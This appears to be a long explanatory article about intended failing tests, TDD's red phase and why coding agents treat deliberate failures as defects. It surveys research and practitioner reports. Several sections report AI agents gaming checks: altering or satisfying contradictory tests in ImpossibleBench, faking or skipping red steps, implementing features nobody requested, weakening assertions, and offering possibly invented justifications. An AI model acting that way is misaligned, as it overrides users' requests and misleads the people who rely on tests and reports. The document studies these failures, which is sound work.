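| Cause of failure | AssertFlip (334 tests) | OpenHands (660 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| broken test environment | 5 (1.5%) | 115 (17.4%) |
| wrong use of a library | 19 (5.7%) | 82 (12.4%) |
| wrong assertion | 21 (6.3%) | 37 (5.6%) |

AssertFlip almost eliminates failures from a broken environment, but it produces wrong assertions about as often as OpenHands does. This makes sense because running the faulty code shows only that the current total is 99. The model has to get the right total, 100, from the bug report.

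### How bug tests look in real projects

In *Understanding Bug-Reproducing Tests*, Hora and Fraser (2026) asked whether bug-reproducing tests differ from other tests. They searched the 121,447 test methods of 15 popular Python systems for tests whose name or comments contain the word "bug" or "regression" and an issue number. They found 642, including 264 in CPython, the main implementation of Python, and 149 in the web framework Django.

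These tests look much like any others. Their median length was 11 lines, against 10 for all tests, and the median number of assertions was two in both groups. About 6% of the bug tests contained a `try` block, which catches errors, against 2% of all tests. An agent would have little chance of recognising a bug test from its code. Bug tests are identifiable by their label, an issue number that developers had put in a comment in 77% of cases and in the test's name in the rest. Hora and Fraser used those labels to find the tests, so they couldn't count bug tests that have no label.

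A bug number is also poor evidence that a failure is intended. Rafi and colleagues found that developers had written 55% of the 1,655 bug-triggering tests in Defects4J only after the bug report, usually as part of the repair. Such a test should pass from then on, and if it fails, the bug may be back. An agent that leaves every failing `test_bug_123` alone would ignore the regressions these tests exist to catch, so it has to find out whether the bug is still open.

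### Hard cases

Users sometimes depend on a bug. Feathers recalls that early in his career someone asked him to fix one, and users complained when he did. He argues, in a passage from his book quoted in *quote characterization tests* (alvarogarcia7, 2016), that the actual behaviour of an old system almost always matters more than the behaviour its designers intended. Suppose an accounting program calls `split_bill`, works out the remainder itself and adds it to the first share, so its bills are correct. An agent notices the 99 in `test_current`, changes it to 100, sees the suite fail and rewrites the function. The suite passes again, but the accounting program still adds the remainder and now charges 101 cents.

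In that situation the owners want 99, at least until they can change both programs together. An expected-failure test that asserts 100 would mislead contributors by presenting the missing cent as a fault that any of them is welcome to repair. The fail-to-pass criterion doesn't help either, because there is no repair to test against. It is more useful to name the program that depends on the 99, ideally in a comment next to the assertion if the project's rules allow it.

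A bug's ticket may be closed while its test still fails. The fix may be incomplete. For MATH-320, a bug in Defects4J, a developer added a fix and a test, then commented that the fix was incomplete, and a later patch completed it and updated the test. Maintainers also close tickets for bugs they have decided not to fix, and a fix may be on a branch that the agent hasn't checked out. Expected-failure markers are often out of date in old repositories, so an agent that sees a closed ticket might delete the marker even though the test still fails.

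It is also possible that the test covers more than one bug:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(reason="bugs 12 and 15")
def test_two_bugs():
    assert sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 100   # bug 12: loses the remainder
    assert split_bill(100, 0) == []         # bug 15: crashes with no people
```

A test stops at its first failed assertion. Before bug 12 is fixed, this test stops at `99 == 100`. After the fix, it reaches the second assertion and stops with a `ZeroDivisionError`. pytest prints the same lower-case `x` both times. An agent that knows only that ticket 12 is closed might delete the marker and break the build, or decide that the fix didn't work and rewrite a correct function. Running the test with `--runxfail` shows that the error has changed. The right edit is to split the test in two and keep the marker on the second half.

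Hora and Fraser found 29 tests that each covered several bugs, including one in Django that covered six, and they recommend splitting such tests. More tests, 134 of the 642, shared a bug with at least one other test, so a single passing test isn't enough to show that the shared bug is gone.

The expected value can be wrong. In an example from the taxonomy, a model wrote a test for the astronomy library Astropy that accepted only an empty list, although other results were also correct. The researchers added a sentence to the bug report telling the model to make its assertions cover all the file formats the function could return, and the next test was right. Similar hints worked for all three wrong assertions they tried. The trial was very small, and each hint pointed to what the model had missed, so the results show that the missing information mattered but not that a general warning would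 help.

For `split_bill`, suppose the person who reported the bug assumed that each share should be rounded up, and wrote a marked test that expects 102. The test fails on the faulty code, which returns 99, and on the repaired code, which returns 100. Even a strict marker doesn't flag the repair, because the test never passes. Any change to the assertion has to be based on the restaurant's rule about odd cents. If the rule is to round shares up, then 102 is right and the repair is wrong. An agent that copies the function's output into the test would write 100 after the repair, but it would have written the faulty 99 before it.

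## Failing tests written before the code

`test_tip` fails because nobody has written the tip option yet. Tests like it come from test-driven development (TDD), in which a programmer writes a failing test, writes the least code that passes it, and then tidies the code. These tests normally fail for a few minutes, while a test for a known bug can fail for years.

### The TDD cycle

Kent Beck published a book on TDD in 2002. He set out the procedure again in December 2023, because people kept criticising TDD for things that weren't part of it. The steps in Beck's *Canon TDD* are, in outline:

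1. List the cases in which the new behaviour should work.
2. Turn exactly one item on the list into a test that runs.
3. Change the code so that this test and all earlier ones pass, adding any new cases to the list.
4. Refactor if necessary, which means improving the structure of the code without changing what it does.
5. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

Programmers call steps 2 to 4 "red, green, refactor". The usual rule, which Shore gives in *AoAD2 Practice*, is to write production code only when a test is failing, and only enough to make that test pass. Each step should be small enough to give feedback within a minute or two.

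The red phase shows that the test can detect the missing behaviour. Suppose someone wants to test the tip option but forgets to pass a tip:

```python
def test_tip_forgotten():
    assert sum(split_bill(100, 4)) == 100
```

This test passes before anyone has written the option, and it would still pass if the option were broken. A programmer who runs it before writing the option sees that something is wrong, but one who wrote the option first would take the pass as confirmation that the option works.

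ploeh blog's *A red-green-refactor checklist* (2019) has four questions for this step: did you run the test, did it fail, did it fail because of an assertion, and was it the last assertion? For `test_tip`, only the first two answers are yes. The test stops with a `TypeError` before it compares any totals, and a test that misspelt the option as `tpi` would stop with the same type of error. One remedy is to add the parameter without using it:

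```python
def split_bill(cents, people, tip=0):
    share = cents // people
    return [share] * people
```

`test_tip` now fails with `assert 100 == 120`, so the call works and the total is short by exactly the tip. To make the test pass, the programmer changes one line to `share = (cents + tip) // people`. The function still loses the remainder on other bills, because the new test doesn't require fixing that. `test_marked` is still an expected failure, and `test_current` still passes.

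Beck is less strict about how a new test first fails. In *Test-Driven Development By Example*, the test may not even compile at first, and the `TypeError` is roughly the Python equivalent. The unused parameter is also production code, though barely, so an agent told to write only the test should leave the function alone and explain the `TypeError`.

Beck also lists common mistakes, such as deleting assertions so that a test seems to pass. Another is copying the code's computed value into the test as the expected result, which he says defeats the double checking that makes TDD valuable. Feathers prescribes the same edit for characterization tests, but a red-phase test has to record what the code should do.

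Beck also considers it a mistake to turn the whole list into tests before making the first one pass, since writing the code for that test may change a decision that affects all the other tests. By this standard, a user who asks an agent for ten failing tests at once isn't doing TDD. Beck doesn't mind people working differently, as long as they don't blame TDD for the result.

### Three requests that mention failing tests

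A user may want the whole cycle or only a part of it.

| Request | When to write production code | Suite at the end | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write failing tests for the tip option." | not at all | red | the agent writes the option too |
| "Add the tip option, writing failing tests first." | after each test has failed | green | the agent writes code too early, or too much of it |
| "Make the failing tip tests pass." | straight away | green | the agent changes the tests |

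When a user asks only for failing tests, any implementation is premature, however good the code is. The user might want to discuss the tests first or have a colleague write the code. When the user also asks for the implementation, code is premature only if the agent writes it before the test has failed or writes more than is needed to pass the current test. When the failing tests already exist and the user wants them to pass, the agent should write the code immediately.

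Small differences in wording can move a request from one row to another. *Red/green TDD*, Willison's guide for people who program with coding agents, recommends the phrase "use red/green TDD". He writes that every good model understands it as an instruction to write the tests, confirm that they fail, and then implement the change. If he is right, the phrase doesn't suit a user who wants the agent to stop before implementing the change.

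In *I Told Claude Code to Do TDD*, the developer Ken Imoto describes a more explicit prompt, in which he told the agent to write a failing test, not to write the implementation "yet", and to confirm the failure "before proceeding". The agent could follow these instructions and still write the implementation in the same turn. Imoto later used two messages. In the first, he told the agent to write the test, run it, show the failure and stop. He asked for the implementation in the second, which he sent only after looking at the failure.

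Beck's own prompt for coding agents is a compromise. Whenever he types "go", the agent writes the next test listed in a plan file, and then only enough code to pass it. Aktagon's *Augmented Coding* (2025), a summary of an essay by Beck, quotes the prompt.

Benchmarks usually cover one of these requests at a time. In SWT-Bench, the agent has to write a test that reproduces a bug. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey of 87 research and supporting records, that writing such a test doesn't show that the agent can repair the bug. A successful repair also doesn't show that the agent wrote a failing test first. Success on SWT-Bench depends only on the test results, so a score doesn't show whether the agent also wrote unwanted production code.

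The survey also describes an experiment in which the model Qwen3.6-27B had to follow one of two rules. It did so every time when the prompt described the rule in words. When only the expected values in the tests distinguished the rules, it switched correctly between them in 60.6% of the paired trials. The trials came from just 20 families of tasks, and the 95% interval runs from 43% to 77%. Still, someone who gives `test_tip` to an agent would be wise to explain in a sentence what the tip option is for.

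### How agents depart from the cycle

*TDD inside the agent loop*, a 2026 article in a series by technologists at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, lists three habits its author had seen in agents before running any experiment. Agents often write the implementation before the tests. They skip running the test to confirm that it fails. They also write more code than the current test requires, so the next test passes without ever having failed.

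The last habit removes the red phase from later tests. Suppose the next item on the list is to make `split_bill` reject negative tips. If the agent adds this check while working on `test_tip`, the test for negative tips will pass on its first run, and nobody can tell from that run whether the test can fail.

Imoto gives an anecdotal count from 30 days of his own commits on one project. His instruction file had a section on TDD, and he had told Claude Code to use TDD for every feature. In six of ten features, he had committed the source file before the test file, by between 90 seconds and 23 minutes. One feature had no test file, only a note to add tests. Commit times may not match the order in which the agent wrote the files, however. With the more explicit prompt, Imoto estimates that the agent complied about eight times in ten. In the other cases, it usually used a stand-in for the part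 of the program that should have failed.

Imoto and Ivett Ördög, who discussed the matter with the Thoughtworks author, suspect that models have seen few examples of step-by-step TDD in training. Imoto eventually stopped relying on prompts and installed a script that blocks edits to source files unless a test is missing or failing. *TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes a system with a similar block.

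People don't follow the cycle reliably either. MOOC.fi's *What is TDD*, a page from an online course, cites a 2017 study in which only 12% of the developers who claimed to do TDD actually did.

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-Coder-30B software issues from five benchmarks. The model reproduced the fault before editing the code 94.4% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from Python projects, but only 7.1% of the time on SWE-bench Pro and between 15.7% and 28.7% on the other three. A result from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to whether the same model will reproduce a fault first elsewhere. These figures aren't rates of TDD, because a reproduction can be a throwaway script.

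To describe what an agent did, Liang and colleagues distinguish a declared test-first protocol from an executed red step. In a red step, the tests must exist before the code and be able to run at that point, and the failure must concern the missing behaviour. An instruction to use TDD, a test file dated earlier than the source file, or a failure caused by a missing import is not enough to establish all three.

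### The Thoughtworks experiment

The author of *TDD inside the agent loop* wanted to know whether TDD is worth requiring when an agent goes through the whole cycle alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new Python programs for three tasks:

- The small task was to check codes for medical appointments and report which rule a bad code broke.
- The medium task was a pipeline in four stages that turned raw strings into a plain-text report.
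- The large task was a loyalty scheme with three tiers of customers, where a customer's tier depended on the past 365 days of spending.

There were five batches, one for the small task, three for the medium and one for the large. Each batch compared two programs written with TDD instructions with two written without them. One medium batch also had two "test-first" programs, for which the agent wrote tests before code but didn't work in small red and green steps. All the agents had instructions to reach at least 80% code coverage.

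Sonnet 4.6 then read the transcripts to judge how well each TDD run had followed the cycle. None followed it perfectly, even though the author had first refined the prompt until it was good enough to use. Agents sometimes skipped or faked the red step, or wrote code before the test. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the finished programs and their tests for quality without knowing how the agent had produced them.

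| Batch | Ranks without TDD | Ranks with TDD | Ranks of test-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | – |
| medium, first | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | – |
| medium, second | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 2, 5 |
| medium, third | 2, 3 | 1, 4 | – |
| large | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | – |

Before the third medium batch, the author revised the TDD prompt to put more weight on design and refactoring. Of the two programs written with the new prompt, one came first and the other last.

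The tests caught faults about equally well with and without TDD. The author measured this with mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to the code and counts how many the tests detect. Scores ranged from 84% to 92% without TDD and 77% to 94% with it. On the small task, the TDD programs had about 20 tests each and scored 93% and 94%, while the others had about 60 tests and scored 90% and 92%.

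TDD was much more expensive. The average run used this many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes:

| Task | Without TDD | With TDD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 119,815 | 1,018,245 | 8.50 |
| medium | 736,486 | 2,181,105 | 2.96 |
| large | 253,621 | 1,239,408 | 4.89 |

The ratios overstate the difference in price. A TDD session has many more turns, and the model rereads the conversation at each one. Most of that text comes from a cache and costs much less than fresh text, but the totals count both equally. The two test-first runs used about 620,000 and 268,000 tokens, both less than either medium run without TDD. This suggests that the extra cost comes from the many small steps rather than from writing tests early, though two runs are weak evidence.

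The author later had Opus search the session records for reasons behind the rankings, this time with the workflows identified. In the runs without TDD and the test-first runs, the agent had designed the whole program before writing anything. In the TDD runs, the design tended to keep the form the first test gave it, and the programs lacked behaviour that the agent hadn't thought to test. TDD didn't prevent useless tests either. In some sessions, a test got its "expected" answer by running the code it was supposed to check.

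The author stresses that this is a small experiment. The three medium batches reused the same two programs written without TDD, so there were only 18 different programs. Opus had little guidance on what counts as quality, and its rankings weren't stable, so a difference of one or two ranks means little. In the first medium batch, it ranked a program with 75 tests above one with 107 and found no correctness bugs in the 75-test program. It reversed their order in the next two batches, and in the last batch it reported that the 75-test program crashed on infinite values.

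The experiment is good evidence that TDD instructions can multiply token use without an obvious benefit on small new programs, but weak evidence that TDD makes programs worse. It can't isolate the effect of the red step, because the TDD runs differed from the others in several ways. Every run was supposed to end with working code, so the results don't show whether an agent would stop after a failing test if a user asked it to.

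### What an agent's own tests can prove

Mohsin and colleagues come closer to measuring how useful the failure is. In their procedure, the agent proposes a repair and a test that reproduces the bug. A program outside the agent then applies the fail-to-pass criterion by running the test with and without the repair. If the test passes both times, the repair gets no credit.

This is a red step done after the code. The whole procedure resolved 264 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified (52.8%). Without the second run it resolved 237 (47.4%), about the same as a simpler method that made eight attempts at each issue and resolved 234. The agent's tests were evidently useful in large part because they were seen to fail on the unrepaired code. An agent that has written its code too early can do the same by setting the change aside and running the test. This shows that the test can fail, but not that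 the agent chose the expected value independently of the code.

The same researchers found a reason to ask ploeh blog's question about assertions. Before they trained the model to write better tests, its median test had no assertions, so it could fail only if something crashed. They rewarded tests that detected faulty versions of a repair, but gave no credit for crashes. After this training, the median test had 11 assertions, and the share of wrong repairs that the model's tests accepted fell from 27% to 12.6%. When they counted crashes as detections, the model's success rate on issues outside its training set was 39.6% instead of 43.0%.

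Mohsin and colleagues tested a prompt that required strict test-driven development (TDD), including a check that the test fails for the right reason. It was one of eight prompts that together solved 305 of the 500 issues at least once. They don't report a separate score for this prompt, so we can't tell from the study whether it helped.

*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has no red step, despite its name. The model writes tests for a missing function and then the function itself, and the system runs the tests only after both are written. The model can then revise both over up to ten rounds. On 224 programming problems, three models scored 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points higher with an instruction to write tests first than without it. On 455 missing functions from real repositories, writing tests first and stopping after one round added about 1.5 to 3 points.

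Most of the improvement came from letting the model revise the tests. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 73.6% of the functions right without tests, 79.6% when it could revise only the code, and 90.8% when it could revise the tests as well. The tests were the model's own drafts, and some were wrong, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the usual advice to leave failing tests alone. If a person has written or approved a test, the same freedom would let the agent alter an assertion to suit its code. As Liang and colleagues note, a pass after such an edit can mean that the test now describes the task better or that it is less strict.

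Most of the functions that TDD-Agent got wrong had passed the agent's own tests. Yu and colleagues conclude that the tests and the code had become consistent with each other, but both missed something the repository required. Suppose an agent takes `tip=20` to mean 20 cents from each person. It writes a test that expects a total of 180, sees it fail, and then writes code that returns 180. The agent has followed the test-first procedure correctly, but its code overcharges the customers.

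Other experiments with TDD instructions have had small and mixed results. Liang and colleagues report on Claude Code, running Haiku 4.5, with two TDD "skills" (reusable sets of instructions). The success rate rose from 21.4% to 28.6% on 14 tasks with one skill and fell from 80% to 70% on ten tasks with the other, a difference of one task in each case.

A larger comparison used Qwen3-Coder-30B on 100 tasks. The model solved 31% of them both with and without TDD instructions, but its changes broke 9.9% of existing tests with the instructions and 6.1% without them. When the researchers added information about which tests each change could affect, the model broke 1.8% of existing tests and solved 29% of the tasks. Liang and colleagues don't combine these figures into an overall effect, which is sensible because the experiments are so different. Their survey comes from a single AI-assisted reading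 of the literature, with no independent check.

### Does a failure count if only the agent sees it?

Willison and the Thoughtworks author disagree about the red step, which is confirming that the tests fail before writing the code. Willison considers this step important, arguing that someone who skips it may end up with a test that already passes and so doesn't check the new code. The Thoughtworks author replies, in effect, that a failure is proof only if someone checks why the test failed. When the agent both writes the test and confirms the failure, a red result shows only that the agent ran something and saw it fail.

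Both are practitioners' opinions, and they concern different faults. Someone can detect a test that already passes by running it, without understanding it. Running `test_tip_forgotten` would reveal the fault whether or not a person was watching. The results of Mohsin and colleagues support Willison here, since their second run improved the outcome with no person involved. However, a separate program ran the tests in that study and compared the results. The study didn't rely on the agent to report a failure, a step that sometimes went wrong in the Thoughtworks runs.

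The Thoughtworks author's objection applies to tests that fail for the wrong reason or require the wrong result. If the test has `tpi` in place of `tip`, it fails both before and after the agent adds the option, so the agent would at least find out that something was wrong. The misunderstood tip is worse, because the test fails at first and then passes, as a correct test would, so neither run would give the agent a reason to reconsider.

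The Thoughtworks author no longer tells agents to write tests first and instead relies on mutation testing to find weak tests. This is a reasonable substitute for one purpose of the red step, because it checks directly whether the tests fail when the code changes. It wouldn't help with the misunderstood tip, because tests that require 180 cents could detect every mutation and still require the wrong total.

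### When a person reviews the failing test

*TDD inside the agent loop* also describes a version of TDD in which the agent writes a failing test and a person checks that it tests the wanted behaviour before the agent writes the code. For `test_tip`, the reviewer would have to read two lines and a failure report. Someone who knows how the restaurant handles tips could see at once whether 120 is right, and could also see whether the `TypeError` comes from the missing option or a spelling mistake.

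The expected value then comes from a source other than the agent, and the reviewer sees it before there is any code for it to match. Once the code exists, an expected total of 180 that matches the program's output can look like evidence that both are correct.

The agent can correct the test freely until the review checkpoint. After that, the test is a requirement, and an agent that can't satisfy it should report this and leave the assertion unchanged. If the user commits the approved test before the agent starts on the code, any later edit to the test will show up as a separate change.

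In practice, the user has to ask for a failing test first and then, in a later request, ask the agent to make it pass. An implementation that arrives with the test is premature, even if the user always intended to ask for one, because the reviewer then has to judge the test with the implementation already in view. Imoto used two messages in this way, and he calls the result the first thing that resembled real TDD. But he had to be there to send both messages, and if he left a feature half finished, the agent would merge the steps again in the next session.

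None of these studies measured how much a reviewer adds. The Thoughtworks experiment covered only agents working alone, and Imoto didn't tally his results with two messages. The argument for the checkpoint is that a reviewer can find the kind of mistake that agents' own tests miss, and can do so with little reading.

A review can also keep a red-phase test failing for much longer than a few minutes. If the reviewer doesn't get to `test_tip` until the next morning, it stays in the test file overnight without a marker, and the option it tests hasn't been written yet. Another agent that runs the suite in the meantime will see a `TypeError` and no sign that the test is awaiting review.

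## Why an agent takes an intended failure for a defect

Suppose a user asks a second agent to correct a comment in `bill.py` while `test_tip` is still waiting for its reviewer. The agent corrects the comment, runs the suite, sees the `TypeError` and writes the tip option. Nobody asked for that, but the reasoning behind it is easy to reconstruct:

1. The task is done when the suite passes.
2. A failing test shows a fault in the code.
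3. Nothing in view says that anyone wants this failure.
4. So something has to change.

This is a reconstruction, not a record of what happens inside a model. Each step is right often enough to be a sensible habit, but can go wrong.

### A green suite as the goal

Some agents are assigned only to make a failing test pass. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Meta that works on one test failure at a time. A rule-based program detects a test failure in merged code, collects the error report and tries to find the change responsible. The agent then edits the code. In the team's benchmark, an attempt succeeds if the failing test now passes.

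The user asked the agent only to correct a comment, not to make the test suite pass. The suite was failing before the agent started, and the request was complete while it was still failing.

A passing test suite is also weaker evidence that an agent's change works than it seems, because the tests may not run the changed code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests (proposed changes) from five coding agents. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines the agents changed in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines.

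Agents sometimes recognize that a failure isn't theirs to fix. *ANTE* (2026), a paper about training agents to anticipate the results of their actions, describes an agent that noted near the end of a task that 13 tests also failed without its change, all because of network errors. It concluded that it had introduced no new failures. Nobody intended those failures, and one run doesn't show how common such caution is. Comparing test results with and without the change would also have shown that the corrected comment had not caused `test_tip` to fail.

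### Code, test or neither

A failing test shows that the code and the test don't match, but not which of them should change. Meta's team limited its benchmark of 123 real failures to cases that a person had fixed by changing source files and not test files. In production, engineers complained that the agent changed the source, or undid the change that had broken the test, when the test needed updating. Engineers made this complaint in six of the 100 comments that Maddila and colleagues analysed. Another 47 comments concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that were flaky. The team then had each test run once more before the agent started, and added an option that let the agent edit test files.

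One engineer described a case close to an intended failure. The engineer thought the agent was "being dumb" when it commented out a check in a test, then realised the edit was "precisely right", because someone had deliberately commented out the corresponding call in the code while dealing with an incident. The reason for the failure was in the code's history, and the agent had a tool for reading earlier changes.

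From February to April 2025, engineers merged 405 of the agent's 1,589 proposed fixes. The number of unmerged fixes doesn't measure how often the agent misread a failure, because engineers never reviewed a fifth of the proposals and rejected others for various reasons. None of the themes in the comments concerns a test that was meant to fail.

Instructions can lead an agent to assume that either the code or the test must be at fault. A repository at CleverThis has a guide for an agent that fixes tests during a redesign, and it covers two cases. If the behaviour has changed on purpose, the agent should update or remove the test, and if the failure shows a bug, it should fix the code. `test_tip` fits neither case, since nobody has changed or broken anything. An agent that had to choose would probably call the failure a bug and implement the option. The guide would need a third case for behaviour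 that nobody has written yet, where the agent reports the failure and leaves it.

### What is in view

Nothing in the repository explains why `test_tip` fails. There is an explanation for `test_marked`, but an agent that reads only pytest's default output wouldn't see it.

*Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies Java tests that stopped working because developers changed the code under test. In one experiment, Codex, running GPT-5.4, tried to repair 27 hard cases. The model had already failed on all of them without the agent's tools, and each came from a commit that changed at least 100 source files. Codex could search both versions of the project and run the tests, but it could edit only the broken test's file. It repaired 12 of the 27, and 20 when it was also given the failure log, the relevant code changes and related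 unchanged code. With so few cases, the size of the gain is uncertain, and the 95% interval is 11 to 48 percentage points.

In one case, from the database Apache IoTDB, developers had made a class abstract, so a test could no longer create an instance of it directly, and had added arguments to another class's constructor. These changes broke the test's set-up code. Without the extra context, Codex assumed that the program's behaviour had changed and rewrote the test's assertions. With the context, it repaired the set-up and left the assertions alone. Rewriting the assertions didn't repair the test, so it looks more like a wrong diagnosis than an attempt to get an easy pass.

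These tests were all supposed to pass after an update, so the study doesn't directly address intended failures. But it shows that an agent can alter an assertion because it missed a fact available in its workspace. Such edits may be uncommon. In a hand-checked sample of about 380 repairs, nearly all by models without an agent's tools, Chen and colleagues found seven that weakened what the test checked.

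### When no edit is right

An agent doesn't have to change anything when tests fail, even if the code is at fault and nobody has explained the failure. It can report the failure or ask about it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested what agents do when no honest edit can make the tests pass.

ImpossibleBench takes 349 tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which has single-function problems, and alters their tests to contradict the written description. Each task has two versions. The "one-off" version changes one expected value. For `split_bill`, the description might say that the shares must add up to the bill, while the test requires them to total 101 cents for a bill of 100. The "conflicting" version adds an assertion that contradicts an existing one, so no ordinary code can satisfy both.

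In the main experiments, the agents were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. The right result was therefore a failing test. Every pass meant the agent had gone against the description or the instructions, and the researchers called the pass rate the "cheating rate".

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks in LiveCodeBench, which has smaller problems, so results on small problems are weak evidence of how a model behaves in a large repository.

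The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the small problems and a modest one on the large. The looser instructions in this table still told the agent not to modify the tests, but didn't tell it to look for flawed ones or to stop:

| Conflicting tasks | Looser instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| SWE-bench, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
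| SWE-bench, Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

The set-up discouraged stopping, because an agent whose submission failed received the test results and another turn, whatever its instructions said about stopping. Zhong and colleagues then gave the agents a phrase to submit if they found an error in the task, and submitting it ended the run at once. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Opus 4.1 was much smaller. For the OpenAI models, at least, much of the trouble seems to have come from having no accepted way to finish with a failing test.

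These models date from 2025, but the behaviour hasn't disappeared. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a rate of 81% on SWE-bench for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in its headline figure. The figure doesn't include the instructions given to the model, so the rate can't be compared with GPT-5's.

ImpossibleBench is the closest of these experiments to an intended failure, because the correct outcome was a failing test. But its tests are wrong, whereas `test_tip` and `test_marked` are correct tests of code that isn't ready. Its agents also had to work on the failing tests, while an agent usually comes across an intended failure when doing something else. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents misread intended failures.

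### Why a marker needs a further explanation

The reasoning that led to the tip option doesn't apply to `test_marked`, because the suite already passes and deleting the marker makes it fail. An agent trying only to make the suite pass would leave the marker in place. If an agent removes it anyway, something else must have prompted the edit.

A standing rule against skipped tests may be one cause. Another change in a repository at CleverThis removed the last skip tags and the settings that excluded skipped tests from a run, so that nobody would think skipping was still allowed. Such a rule can be reasonable, but an agent might also apply it to expected-failure markers, which are not skips. Agents don't always follow a repository's instructions, so the rule alone wouldn't guarantee the edit.

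An agent might also read the marker as neglected work, because "known bug" in a reason text sounds like an item on a to-do list. This reading is often correct for old skip markers, as Kim and colleagues found with disabled Java tests.

Even good documentation could encourage the mistake. Ganssle advises contributors to remove the marker and see whether the suite still passes, as a check on a finished repair. An agent that took this as the first step would delete the marker, see `99 == 100`, and rewrite the function to make the suite pass again. It would be following the same reasoning as with `test_tip`, but about a failure it had exposed by deleting the marker.

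Nobody has compared these explanations in an experiment, but they call for different remedies. A clearer reason text would help if the agent mistakes the marker for a sign of neglected work, but not if it is following a rule that bans all markers.

### Training, habit and missing context

An agent may take an intended failure for a defect because of its training. Benchmarks commonly count a task as solved when failing tests pass, but Zhong and colleagues point out that passing them usually doesn't show whether a solution is genuine or a shortcut. If developers train models on similar tasks, the models could learn to make any failing test pass. Rewards can change how a model treats tests, as they did when Mohsin and colleagues trained a model to write stronger ones.

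That experiment concerned writing tests, not leaving a failing one alone. ImpossibleBench offers only a hint about why agents don't leave failing tests alone. Agents with more tools generally passed more of the impossible tasks, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that this is because developers mostly train models in set-ups with tools. They didn't train a model to test this idea. Training is also probably not the only cause, since stricter instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate on the small impossible problems from 92% to 1%. Training may produce a default that clear instructions can override, though the strict instructions had rather little effect on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

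Imoto and Ördög suggest that models have seen few examples of step-by-step TDD, but this explanation has weaker support. It fits the Thoughtworks runs in which agents skipped or faked the red step, but nobody has counted TDD examples in a training set or shown that adding more would help. A shortage of examples could explain why an agent writes the tip option too early, but it would hardly explain why an agent deletes an `xfail` marker.

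Of the three causes, missing context has the best evidence, because Chen and colleagues varied the context and kept the agent, the model and the tasks the same. It is also the only one a project can address without retraining a model.

### Misreading or knowingly making the check pass

An agent that changes 100 to 99 in `test_plain` may have concluded that a bill can lose a cent, or it may have recognized that 100 is correct and changed it to make the test pass. The edit is the same in both cases. Supplying the missing information should prevent the first case, which is an honest misreading, but it would not prevent the second.

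An agent's own explanation doesn't settle whether it cheated deliberately or misunderstood the task. In one ImpossibleBench task, the description asked for Django's MySQL code to stop using an outdated option name, but the altered test required the outdated name to take precedence whenever both names were present. Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues write that they can't tell whether the model made up this justification on purpose or misunderstood the task. The "cheating rate" therefore counts passes on tests that contradict the task description, and some of those passes may have come from misreadings.

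In SpecGuard, Biyani and Dvijotham altered tests in the style of ImpossibleBench and asked GPT-5.6 Sol only to judge whether each task contradicted itself, so the model had no test to pass. It could read the code and the tests and run commands, and its verdict was the majority of five answers. It found no conflict in 39.8% of the altered tasks. "Inconclusive" was also allowed but was never the majority answer. A model can evidently overlook such a contradiction even when it has nothing to gain from doing so. An agent at work should overlook fewer, because it has a failure report that points to the disputed line.

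GPT-5's results with the option to stop support the opposite conclusion. Its rate fell from 54% to 9%, which couldn't have happened if the model had been unable to recognise most of the faulty tasks. The two results come from different models and somewhat different tasks, and together they suggest that both kinds of error happen.

An experiment on intended failures could separate them more directly:

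- Run the same task with and without a line that says the test should fail until Monday's review. If the line stops the edits, they were misreadings.
- Give the agent an accepted way to finish with a red test. Edits that continue can't be blamed on the lack of an exit.
- Ask the model, in a separate session with nothing to fix, whether the failure looks intended. If it says yes there but edits the test when at work, it isn't short of information.

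SpecGuard is a tool for finding contradictory tasks before an agent starts on them. One model, which doesn't see the tests, turns the task description into a small executable specification in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. A second model translates the tests, and a third connects the two translations. If they disagree, the tool tries to prove the conflict. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected 57.0% of the altered SWE-bench tasks and proved the conflict in 51.1%. It wrongly cleared 8.1% and called the rest inconclusive. On 22 faulty tests that Biyani and Dvijotham had collected from GitHub, it reported a conflict for nine, no conflict for one and an inconclusive result for 12. The proofs depend on accurate translations, and a reviewer judged 52 of 60 sampled proofs faithful to their tasks.

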